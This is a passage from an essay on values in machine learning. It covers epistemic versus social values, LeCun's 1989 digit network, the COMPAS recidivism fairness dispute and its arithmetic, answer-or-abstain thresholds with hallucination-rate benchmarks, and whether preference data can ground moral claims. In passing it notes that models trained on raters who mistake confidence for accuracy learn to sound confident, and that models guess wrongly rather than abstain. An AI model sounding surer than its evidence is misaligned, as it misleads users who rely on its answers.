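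Dotan says non-epistemic values remain essential even when we rule out some situations. Sterkenburg replies that people can rule them out because of what they believe about the subject, and that their aim is accuracy. Caring about patients doesn't help anyone guess which of the eight outcomes will happen, but it can be a reason to treat a missed stroke as worse than a false alarm.

### A digit reader from 1989

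In 1989 Yann LeCun and six colleagues described a neural network that read handwritten digits. Sterkenburg uses it to show how epistemic and other reasons combine in practice.

The choice of problem was already value-laden. The team thought reading digits had great practical value, and a post office could use such a system to replace people who read zip codes. The training data came from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and someone had to judge that these were representative enough. The team noticed that some of the network's mistakes involved styles of handwriting missing from the training set.

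The learning algorithm then had to use labelled images, each 16 by 16 pixels, to find a general way of assigning a digit from 0 to 9. The general rule was roughly empirical risk minimisation, but the team couldn't simply minimise the number of mistakes, because a tiny change to one of the network's weights (its parameters) usually leaves that number the same and so doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. They instead minimised the average squared error of the network's ten outputs, one for each digit. This was a practical choice, and other smooth formulas would have worked too.

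The network's architecture contained the assumptions about the subject. It was an early *convolutional* network, which looks for the same small features, such as edges, at every position in the image. The team had factual reasons for this design. People had found that combining local features works well for recognising shapes, a feature worth detecting in one corner is probably worth detecting in another, and a 3 is still a 3 if it moves slightly to the left. Using the same weights everywhere also left fewer to learn, which the team expected, citing learning theory, to improve results on new images. These reasons are epistemic, and accepting them doesn't depend on any view about the postal service.

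The team also made choices that had less to do with handwriting. They had to pick a mathematical function for the network's units and random starting values for its weights, and they were guided partly by what made training easier. Sterkenburg borrows the term "epistemically unforced" for such choices, since the search for truth doesn't single out one option. Finally, someone had to decide how many misread digits were acceptable, which depends on the use, because a misread digit on a cheque could empty somebody's account while a misread zip code delays mail.

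So every stage involved non-epistemic reasons, but inside the learning algorithm these reasons were mostly about convenience. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with the ethical and social values that Johnson has in mind. If practical values count as non-epistemic, he is right that no real learning algorithm is free of non-epistemic values. This conclusion is much milder than Johnson's, since it is hard to see whom the team could have wronged by its choice of starting weights.

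He also doubts that the learning algorithm can be kept separate for long. The squared-error formula helped both to state the problem and to solve it. In today's much larger networks, the assumptions seem to lie in both the architecture and the training procedure, and theorists don't fully understand why these networks do so well on new cases.

### Six stages and a whole field

The social and ethical choices are easier to find if one looks at the whole process. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, studies programs such as COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. He identifies at least six stages at which developers make trade-offs that reflect values. For a hospital's stroke model, they might look like this:

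1. *Identifying and framing the problem.* The hospital could predict strokes, or it could predict which patients will cost it most.
2. *Choosing data and deciding what the model must be able to do.* Records from one city may not represent patients in the countryside.
3. *Balancing accuracy and explainability.* The most accurate model may be one that no doctor can follow.
4. *Choosing a conception of fairness.* The developers might want false alarms to be equally common among men and women.
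5. *Choosing outputs.* The model could report a 12% risk or just "medium".
6. *Deciding how transparent to be in use.* The hospital could publish the model or let the supplier keep it secret.

Buchholz disputes the common view that only non-epistemic values can settle the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Ratti (2026) points out in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that epistemic standards need interpreting too. An engineer who wants a model to use few resources could measure running time, arithmetic operations or passes through the data. Standards can also conflict. Adding patients from a poor district can make a hospital's data more representative but lower its quality if their records have many gaps.

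Values may also affect which algorithms a whole field considers good. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, examine the rise of neural networks after one succeeded in the 2012 ImageNet competition, a test of image recognition. Neural networks tend to do best with huge amounts of data and computing power, while other types of model can do better with little data. Dotan and Milli argue that as neural networks became popular, researchers came to compare models mainly in settings with plentiful data and computing power, which made neural networks look even better. They say this way of comparing models favours the centralisation of power and works against privacy and the environment.

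In Ward's terms, these are goods that the researchers' choice affects. A researcher who trains on millions of photographs may not want to strengthen large companies, but once she knows that her choice strengthens them, she has to consider whether the gain in accuracy is worth it.

### Legitimate and illegitimate influences

If values are unavoidable, people need a way to tell acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. A developer may have good reason to give extra weight to missed strokes, but not to quietly drop from the test the patients his model gets wrong.

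*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* distinguishes five types of answer to the question of which value influences on machine learning are acceptable. Some writers judge the values themselves, allowing fairness and forbidding racism, for instance, but citizens disagree about which values to allow. Many engineers judge by consequences and accept any influence that doesn't reduce a model's measured performance, which leaves out harms that nobody measures. Douglas judges by the role a value plays and forbids using one in place of evidence. The last two types judge by whether developers kept to standards that other people rely on, or by whether the whole social system around the research meets certain conditions.

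To choose among these answers, the paper proposes a test called *contextual adequacy*, which draws on Parker's work on scientific models. A good answer should lead to systems that suit their purpose, users and setting. One of the paper's examples is an academic recruitment tool that scores the sentiment of applicants' CVs. The tool rates "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive and "I am interested in a software development role" as neutral. Even if it measured sentiment perfectly, it could be useless for finding good lecturers.

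Contextual adequacy is a good test for rejecting such tools, but it doesn't assess the purpose itself, and a system can suit a bad purpose very well. The paper accepts that people should sometimes reject the purpose outright, which requires a moral judgment that the test doesn't supply.

Douglas's rule handles the two developers better. The developer who gives extra weight to missed strokes uses a value to decide how bad each error is, but still relies on the patients' records to count the errors. The one who drops the awkward patients replaces the evidence with his wish for a good result. The rule is less helpful to a team that could make its model more accurate for women by making it slightly less accurate for men. The team can measure both changes honestly, but it can't use the rule to decide how much accuracy for men to give up, or whether the team, the hospital or the patients should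 make that choice.

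## Is a prediction neutral if someone else makes the decision?

A team that can't decide how much accuracy for men to give up to improve accuracy for women may prefer to leave the question to someone else. Its program would report each patient's chance of a stroke, and doctors would decide what to do. Jeffrey recommended this division of labour to scientists. It is the most practical defence of neutrality for software, since many systems already work this way.

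For years, judges in many American criminal courts have seen a score for the risk that a defendant will offend again when deciding whether to release the defendant before trial. One of the best-known tools for producing these scores is COMPAS, which the company Northpointe developed and Biddle used to identify his six stages. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a COMPAS questionnaire on arriving at the jail. The software turned the answers into several scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

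### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against black defendants. Its article *Machine Bias* begins with two people from Broward County. Brisha Borden, a black teenager who had taken a child's bicycle, got a high score. Vernon Prater, a white man who had shoplifted some tools and had already been to prison for armed robbery, got a low one. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

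Two cases prove very little, so the reporters also did a statistical analysis, which they set out in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request they obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people with scores from before their trial and searched public records for later arrests. To compare errors, they used 7,214 people with two years of follow-up, and treated any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. This group included 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants:

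| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score, while white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than black ones to have a low score.

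Northpointe relied on the last row, arguing that the test was unbiased because a medium or high score was about equally predictive for both groups. This appeals to a judge, who can see the score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. The researchers Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp reanalysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to CJI, the institute where Bechtel worked. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica repeated that about 60% of those rated higher risk had reoffended in both groups, and said that the problem was how the errors were distributed among the rest. The two sides largely agreed about the numbers but disagreed about which of them measured fairness.

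### The arithmetic behind the dispute

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict was not peculiar to COMPAS. Say that a tool "flags" people when it predicts a new arrest. Four quantities then describe its performance in any group:

- *p*, the *base rate*, is the share of the group who will have a new arrest.
- PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of flagged people who will have a new arrest.
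- FNR, the *false negative rate*, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool didn't flag.
- FPR, the *false positive rate*, is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool flagged.

Take a group of *N* people. In it, *pN* people will have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR)*pN* of them. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. The number of people with no new arrest is (1 − *p*)*N*, and dividing by it gives

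FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people will have a new arrest and the tool flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of all flags, so the tool also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who will have no new arrest, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group the base rate is 30%. The tool correctly flags 180 of the 300 people who will have a new arrest and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, a false positive rate of about 17%. In both groups a flag is equally reliable and the tool misses the same share of people who will have a new arrest, but among people who will not, those in the first group are more than twice as likely to be flagged.

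If two groups reoffend at different rates, and the people a tool flags are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, then the tool's false positive and false negative rates can't both be the same across the groups, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or flags no future reoffenders. In Broward County the two groups' reoffending rates were 51% and 39%, so any tool whose flags were equally reliable for both groups, but sometimes wrong, would have had at least one error rate that differed between them.

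*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for systems that report probabilities without flagging anyone. It considers three conditions. The first is *calibration*, which requires that of the people in each group with a score of, say, 30%, about 30% reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't reoffend do too. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

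### What the theorem leaves open

The result rules out a combination of properties, so someone has to decide which to give up. A court could keep flags equally reliable and equalise false positive rates by letting false negative rates differ between groups. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white rate in this way would mean missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended, up from 28%. The court could instead use a different cutoff for each group, which she thinks may be preferable in some cases. Two defendants with the same score could then get different labels because of their race.

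How much an imbalance matters depends on what happens to the people with high scores. If a medium or high score meant 60 extra days in jail, black defendants who were not going to reoffend would spend on average about 13 days longer there than white defendants who were not going to reoffend. But some agencies use scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble, and a person mistakenly given a high score may benefit from that help. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation, and Chouldechova says that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Hume's law would lead us to expect this, since the equation contains no premise about whom a court ought to protect from which mistake.

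Returning to unaided judges wouldn't avoid the conflict either. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to any way of assigning risk, including a judge's intuitive estimates. Chouldechova adds that a large body of research has found data-driven tools more accurate than professionals' judgment.

Very different scores can be calibrated, so calibration alone does not make a developer neutral. Someone who agrees with Jeffrey could reasonably argue that it does, because calibration is a form of accuracy, accuracy is an epistemic value, and the unequal errors come from the world and from the cutoff a court chooses. But a tool that gave every black defendant in ProPublica's sample a score of 51% and every white defendant 39% would be perfectly calibrated in both groups while ignoring everything the defendants had done. Adding previous convictions would better separate higher-risk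 from lower-risk defendants, but so might adding a defendant's postcode or a parent's prison record, and the developer would have to decide what information a court may hold against someone.

### What goes into a probability

A probability is the probability of some outcome. Judges want to know about future crime, but nobody has a complete record of crimes, so ProPublica counted new arrests within two years. It followed Northpointe's description of what the score was for, and left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. Many offenders are never arrested. According to FBI statistics cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015.

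Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime within two years, and that police arrest 60% of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and 40% in the second, so the rates of new arrests are 24% and 16%. A perfectly calibrated forecast of arrests would give people in the first neighbourhood a 50% higher risk, even though they commit crimes equally often. The forecast would be accurate about arrests, but it would mislead a judge who took it for a forecast of crime, and she might send more people from the first neighbourhood to jail because more police work there. The base rates in the COMPAS dispute may have the same defect, though nobody can tell from the arrest records alone how large it is.

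Data can also contain ordinary mistakes. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% matched a defendant to the wrong criminal record, often because of a misspelt name or a wrong date of birth. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a larger problem. The dataset wrongly included some people who had a new arrest but less than two full years of follow-up. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. It hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. But with those error rates and the lower base rate, the equation puts the share of flagged defendants who reoffend at about 52% instead of 61%. Correcting the mistake takes no value judgment, but it means that a judge who thought three in five people with such scores would reoffend was relying on a flawed count.

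Whether equal scores mean equal risk also depends on the groups being compared. Among people rated high risk, 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward County didn't use. Equal scores therefore meant roughly equal risk across races but not between men and women, and somebody had to decide which comparisons to check.

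Finally, a COMPAS score isn't a probability. A score of 8 ranks a defendant as riskier than most, and does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Labeling a score as high risk adds a further judgment. Some critics of ProPublica said it should have counted only scores of 8 and above as predictions of reoffending. When ProPublica did so, the gap in false positives between black and white defendants grew to three to one. Chouldechova replies that courts are often interested in risk scores because they think missing a future offender is worse than flagging someone wrongly, and she cites estimates that it is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad. Under the threshold formula from Rudner's argument, a ratio of 2.6 means flagging anyone whose chance of reoffending is above 28%, and a ratio of 15 lowers that threshold to about 6%. Arrest records can't establish which ratio is right, because that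 depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would not have reoffended.

Northpointe could solve the label problem by printing a percentage and leaving the cutoff to the court. It would still have to choose an outcome to predict, but it could at least print "chance of a new arrest" on the form where judges now read "risk".

### What judges do with the scores

If judges simply followed the scores, the division of labour between prediction and decision would not exist in practice. *Machine Bias* describes a Wisconsin case in which this nearly happened. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the lawyers on both sides had agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge, James Babler, saw Zilly's COMPAS scores, rejected the agreement and sentenced him to two years in prison. At a later hearing Tim Brennan, the software's creator, testified that he hadn't designed it for sentencing.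 Babler reduced the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the score.

Larger studies of tools other than COMPAS suggest that most judges are harder to influence. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. Megan Stevenson found that judges changed their practice markedly at first but then drifted back towards their old habits, and that pretrial releases rose only slightly. Alex Albright, who studied the same law, found that judges overrode the default of release without cash bail more often for black defendants with a moderate score than for similar white defendants. In Virginia, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but often made exceptions for young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky largely because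 of their age. The tool did not noticeably reduce imprisonment or reoffending.

A more recent experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, is better evidence because the judge saw an assessment only in randomly chosen cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that seeing it did not make cash bail decisions noticeably more accurate.

These findings support part of the neutrality defence, because judges do bring their own values to the decision. The Virginia judges who spared teenagers were presumably acting as Jeffrey hoped a decision-maker would. But a developer can't cite the judge's freedom as proof that the score has no influence, since sentences in Virginia changed with it. Albright's finding also means that a tool that is fair on paper may not be fair when judges use it. One has to study the score and the judges together to learn whether the score treats people fairly, and a developer who knows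 how courts use its labels can foresee some of the harm.

### When a language model has to answer or abstain

Language models often skip the step in which someone else decides. When a person asks for the maximum safe dose of a drug, the model usually gives a figure without a probability, so it has in effect already decided that its evidence was good enough.

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer costs *k* points, and "I don't know" gains nothing. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, answering gains *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) points on average. This is more than zero when

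*q* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

This is the acceptance threshold again, where *k* is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the harm of withholding a right one. If *k* is 0, as in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess. If *k* is 1, it should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, which may be fine for settling a pub bet. A nurse checking a dose might set *k* at 99, and would then want an answer only if it was more than 99% likely to be right. A model with an 80% chance of being right should therefore answer the person in the pub but not the nurse, even though it knows the same thing in both cases.

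The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Its test, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and abstaining earns nothing, so the firm has chosen a *k* of 1. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that when the test launched, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

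Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The rate varies widely among leading models. In late October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort (a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering), 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

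A rate of 59% means that the model gives a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it doesn't get right, not that 59% of its answers are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest overall score on the test, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the remaining 21%. With a *k* of 1, this is an excellent result. If *k* were 9, the same answers would score about −29, and a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat it. Fable might well have answered fewer questions if it had been told about the higher penalty, but a ranking can still depend heavily on a number that the tester chose.

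It is tempting to treat the rates as a record of each company's policy on guessing. They may equally reflect how well a model can tell what it knows. Imagine three models that each face the same ten questions and would get six right if they answered them all:

- The first gives itself a 60% chance on each question, which is accurate. With a *k* of 1 it should answer all ten. It gets four wrong and abstains on none, so its hallucination rate is 100%.
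- The second gives itself a 95% chance on each. It also answers all ten and has a rate of 100%, but it would have gone on answering, wrongly, if *k* had been 9.
- The third is as accurate about its chances as the first, but its developer trained it to answer only when it is at least 90% sure. It abstains on all ten questions, so its rate is 0%.

The rate distinguishes the first model from the third, which differs from it only in policy, but not from the second, which differs from it only in calibration. A tester could tell the first and second models apart by asking for probabilities, or by stating the penalty in the question and checking whether the model answers less often when the penalty is high.

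OpenAI's recent models suggest that both things can change. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. A stricter threshold alone would normally lower accuracy, because some guesses are lucky. That accuracy didn't fall suggests that the newer model could answer more questions without guessing, or was better at detecting when it would be guessing. The 59% for its successor isn't strictly comparable, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

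Some differences may not result from anyone's policy. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort. A user who turns the setting up hoping for a more careful answer may also get a model that is more likely to guess.

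## Can a machine learn what ought to be done from data about people?

If a model should answer a question from someone in a pub but not the same question from a nurse, it needs an estimate of how bad a mistake would be in each case. Developers rarely write this estimate down as a number. The model mostly learns it from text people have written and the answers they prefer.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what to do about her ninety-year-old mother, who wants to stop taking her blood pressure pills. Answer A tells her to make sure her mother keeps taking them. Answer B suggests finding out why her mother wants to stop and talking to the doctor together. A rater prefers B, and the developer records the choice. That record is descriptive, and so is "80% of raters prefer B". By Hume's law, no number of such records entails that the woman ought to follow B, yet developers use them to train a model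 that will give her that advice.

### A premise the data can't supply

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that preference training has a basic weakness because it records which answer a rater chose but not why. The developer gets the same record whether she chose answer B from a deep conviction about old people's freedom, chose it on a whim, copied what she thought others would choose, misread answer A, or wanted to push future chatbots in a direction she likes. Spizzirri adds that more records wouldn't help, because they would still show only what people chose and not what they ought to have chosen.

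This argument conflates two problems. The first is that a rater may choose B on a whim or after misreading something. A developer can address this, for instance by asking raters to explain their choices or by showing them the same pair a week later. The results would also be descriptive data, but they would be evidence of why the rater chose B. The second problem is that this evidence wouldn't establish that a carefully considered choice of B is right. Only the second problem comes from Hume's law.

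Spizzirri considers the objection that nobody has to derive values from data alone. A developer can assume a normative framework and use data to fill in the details. For example, she might assume that an assistant ought to give the answer that well-informed raters would prefer, then use ratings to find out which answer that is. *Assistance games*, in which a machine treats a person's goals as unknown and learns about them by interacting with her, work this way. They assume that the person has a utility function, which ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number.

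Spizzirri replies that this only moves the gap, because the assumption is false and is "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If so, no utility function can represent them all, and an instruction to be "helpful and harmless" states a conflict without resolving it.

The framework is a normative premise that the data didn't supply, as the reply says. But every argument for an "ought" needs such a premise, and a doctor who thinks her patients' wishes matter didn't get that from data either. Berlin's view, which philosophers still dispute, counts against one framework, and a developer could choose another that leaves some options unranked. Spizzirri points out that the machine must still pick one of the unranked options when it acts, but the daughter must also pick one.

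Developers can also write down their premises. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt different morals*, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets standards of honesty "substantially higher" than typical human ones. Anthropic could not have derived that requirement by averaging how honest people are.

### One habit, four explanations

A machine has to work out what a person's goals are before anyone can ask whether they are good. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone can't determine those goals. They describe a person in two parts. Her *reward function*, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. Her *planner*, *p*, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all her skill, bias and forgetfulness. Her *policy*, π, is what she does in every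 situation. A planner and reward function together fit her if *p*(*R*) = π.

Take a patient who swallows her pill on weekdays and skips it at weekends. At least four pairs fit:

| Explanation | Reward on weekdays (take / skip) | Reward at weekends (take / skip) | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Picks the higher reward |
| Perverse | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Picks the lower reward |
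| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Follows a fixed habit |
| Forgetful | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Picks the higher reward on weekdays, forgets at weekends |

The rational patient wants to do exactly what she does. The perverse patient has the opposite rewards but always acts against her wishes, so she behaves the same way. The indifferent patient wants nothing. Most people would guess that the patient is forgetful, in which case a helpful machine would remind her on Saturday. If she is rational, the reminder is a nuisance, and if she is perverse, the machine should hide her pills from Monday to Friday.

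Watching the patient for longer wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the machine has her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that haven't come up. Suppose she would take the pill on a Saturday if her phone reminded her. She could be forgetful, or she could be rational and want weekend pills only when her phone buzzes. That would be a strange thing to want, but nothing she does rules it out.

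### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any pair that fits the patient, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy. This takes very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But it also takes very little code to build the rational, perverse and indifferent pairs from the policy. For the rational pair, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then picks the action with the highest reward. These three explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation that fits her can be.

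A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is almost equally simple. Let −*p* be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what *p* would do. Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π,

so reversing both parts leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the program. A preference for simplicity can't tell us whether the forgetful patient wants her pills or wants to avoid them.

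These results hold for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is usually *more* complicated than the silly ones. Their evidence is that human irrationality is full of detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such facts.

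A machine might do better by examining how a person reaches her decisions. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and believe, given the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above a half or below it. But we would have to know that the variable called "chance of winning" really represents that, and human brains have no labelled variables. The result therefore limits what we can learn from behaviour, but leaves open whether facts about brains could determine what a person wants.

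### The assumption inside preference training

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, a machine can't choose between the explanations without *normative assumptions* about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree that somebody is acting against her own interests.

A common assumption in machine learning is that people usually pick what they want more, and make more mistakes when the options are close. Preference training has this assumption built in. If *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of two answers, the standard formula puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

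1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

For a difference of one point, this formula gives the 73% mentioned earlier. If raters instead tended to pick the *worse* answer, the minus sign in the exponent would disappear, and the same choices would lead to the same scores with their signs reversed. This version fits every possible set of ratings as well as the original does. Developers reject it because they assume that raters tend to pick the better answer, which is surely reasonable, but they could not have learned this from the ratings.

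The assumption fails when people repeatedly make the same mistake. If our patient forgets her pill every weekend, a machine that treats all mistakes as random will infer that she would rather not take it. Likewise, if raters regularly mistake confidence for accuracy, a model trained on their choices will learn to sound confident.

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's problem, but it concerns only how to infer what a person wants from what she does, and doesn't address whether anyone ought to help her get it.

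### "Must" as a cue

Models that learn about obligation from text might learn which words usually accompany it without learning what creates it. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested this with several kinds of sentence, about 445 of each. Some described everyday acts, such as "I play with the boy's cars". Others combined a role with a task, such as a laboratory technician keeping samples sealed until testing. The researchers added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to each sentence and asked models to answer 1 if it was "deontic", meaning that it expressed an obligation, and 0 if not. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, as of May 2025, and several smaller open models from that period or earlier.

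GPT-4o classed 2% of the everyday sentences as obligations without the added words and 98% with them. For sentences about roles, the figure rose from 6% to 99%, so the model missed nearly all the technician's duties without the added words.

Park and colleagues also asked 100 people to rate how far some of these sentences implied an obligation, with and without "must":

| Average rating | Everyday, without | Everyday, with | Role, without | Role, with |
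|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.90 | 3.33 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 4.90 | 0.30 | 4.95 |

The paper gives the scale as 0 to 5 in one place and 1 to 5 in another, so it is safer to compare the changes than the levels. For everyday sentences, "must" raised people's ratings by about 1.4 points and GPT-4o's by 4.8. People respond to the word too, but also to the situation.

The result is less damaging than it looks, because linguists use "deontic" for the language of obligation, and "I must play with the boy's cars" does use that language. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o classified almost none of the everyday sentences that way, with or without the added words, though the words still affected some other models' answers. The team also wrote 110 stories about people who couldn't easily meet an obligation, such as a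 food bank volunteer with a family emergency. Adding "must" to these stories made little difference to whether the models judged that the person still had to comply. The experiment shows that the models relied on a word when labelling sentences, but not that writing "must" creates a duty for them.

This tendency was also fairly easy to reduce. In a separate run on everyday sentences with the added words, six models classed 88% as obligations on average. Showing the models four labelled examples reduced this to 41%, and also asking them to reason reduced it to 28%.

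### Newer models and a look inside

GPT-4o is old by the standards of late 2026, and the closest test of newer models examines a related weakness. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families twenty moral dilemmas and asked about each in many equivalent ways. Someone who says "yes" to "Do you approve?" should say "no" to "Do you oppose?", but the models often didn't. With its reasoning turned off and "yes" listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 supported the same course of action 91 percentage points more often when supporting it meant answering "no" than when it meant answering "yes".

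Most of that gap came from the word "no", and the rest from its position. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, showed almost no gap with its reasoning turned off. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced everything else, the model was still strongly biased toward the affirmative verdict. Every model showed at least one bias of this kind, although Claude Opus 5 had only small ones with its reasoning set to the maximum.

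The models' answers were much more consistent when they didn't have to be yes or no. Huang had the models rate each option on a scale and, separately, explain their decision in free text, from which another model recorded the decision. The two methods gave similar results, with a typical correlation of 0.87. The models' moral judgments therefore seem fairly stable, but a developer who measures them with a single yes-or-no question may get them wrong.

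In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) searched 14 small open models for the parts that produce moral judgments. Many internal features that seemed to represent morality responded mainly to the word "morally". But the researchers also found attention heads (components that carry information between words) that affected the models' moral judgments even without that word. Disabling these heads removed 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable acts, whereas disabling ten random heads removed 1% to 3%.

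The same heads were also active when the models judged rude remarks, risky shortcuts and ugly murals. The models therefore do more than react to cue words, but they seem to have no separate mechanism for moral judgment. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people have one.

### Learning morality from examples

People also learn much of their morality from examples. A parent tells a child that pulling the cat's tail is cruel, and the child works out what else is cruel without deducing it from anything. If descriptive data could never teach anyone what ought to be done, children couldn't learn it from examples either.

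*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that accounts of human moral judgment usually include feelings, bodily experience and taking part in shared practices, as well as reasoning. This may explain why children learn differently from models, and perhaps better. But a child's feelings are facts about the child, so Hume's law applies to them too. They provide starting assumptions that the child shares with other people, and a model may acquire some of the same assumptions from what people write.

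Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested how much morality models absorb from text alone. They gave statements such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" to four open models that had had no preference training, without saying which statements were true. A search program then looked for a set of true and false labels that contained no contradictions and in which the model could predict each label from the others. On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million moral judgments, the labels it found matched the answer key at least 81% of the time for every model. This was as good as, or better than, training the models on human labels.

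This is good evidence that models know a lot about what people consider right and wrong, but weaker evidence that they know what *is* right, because the answer key is a collection of opinions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that most of these opinions came from educated American crowd workers, and the makers of Norm Bank released it as a description of the workers' views, not as a standard. A set with every label reversed would also contain no contradictions, so a model presumably favours the usual set because of what it has already learned from people.

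Another of the team's tests shows how easily description and prescription get mixed up. The models had to judge statements about rights, such as "women have the right to equal pay", and rejecting one counted as an error. They made far fewer errors when the statements said "should have". Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that models have learned people's aspirations. Another possible explanation is that some of the rejections counted as errors accurately described countries whose laws don't grant the right in question.

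### Can models reason about morals?

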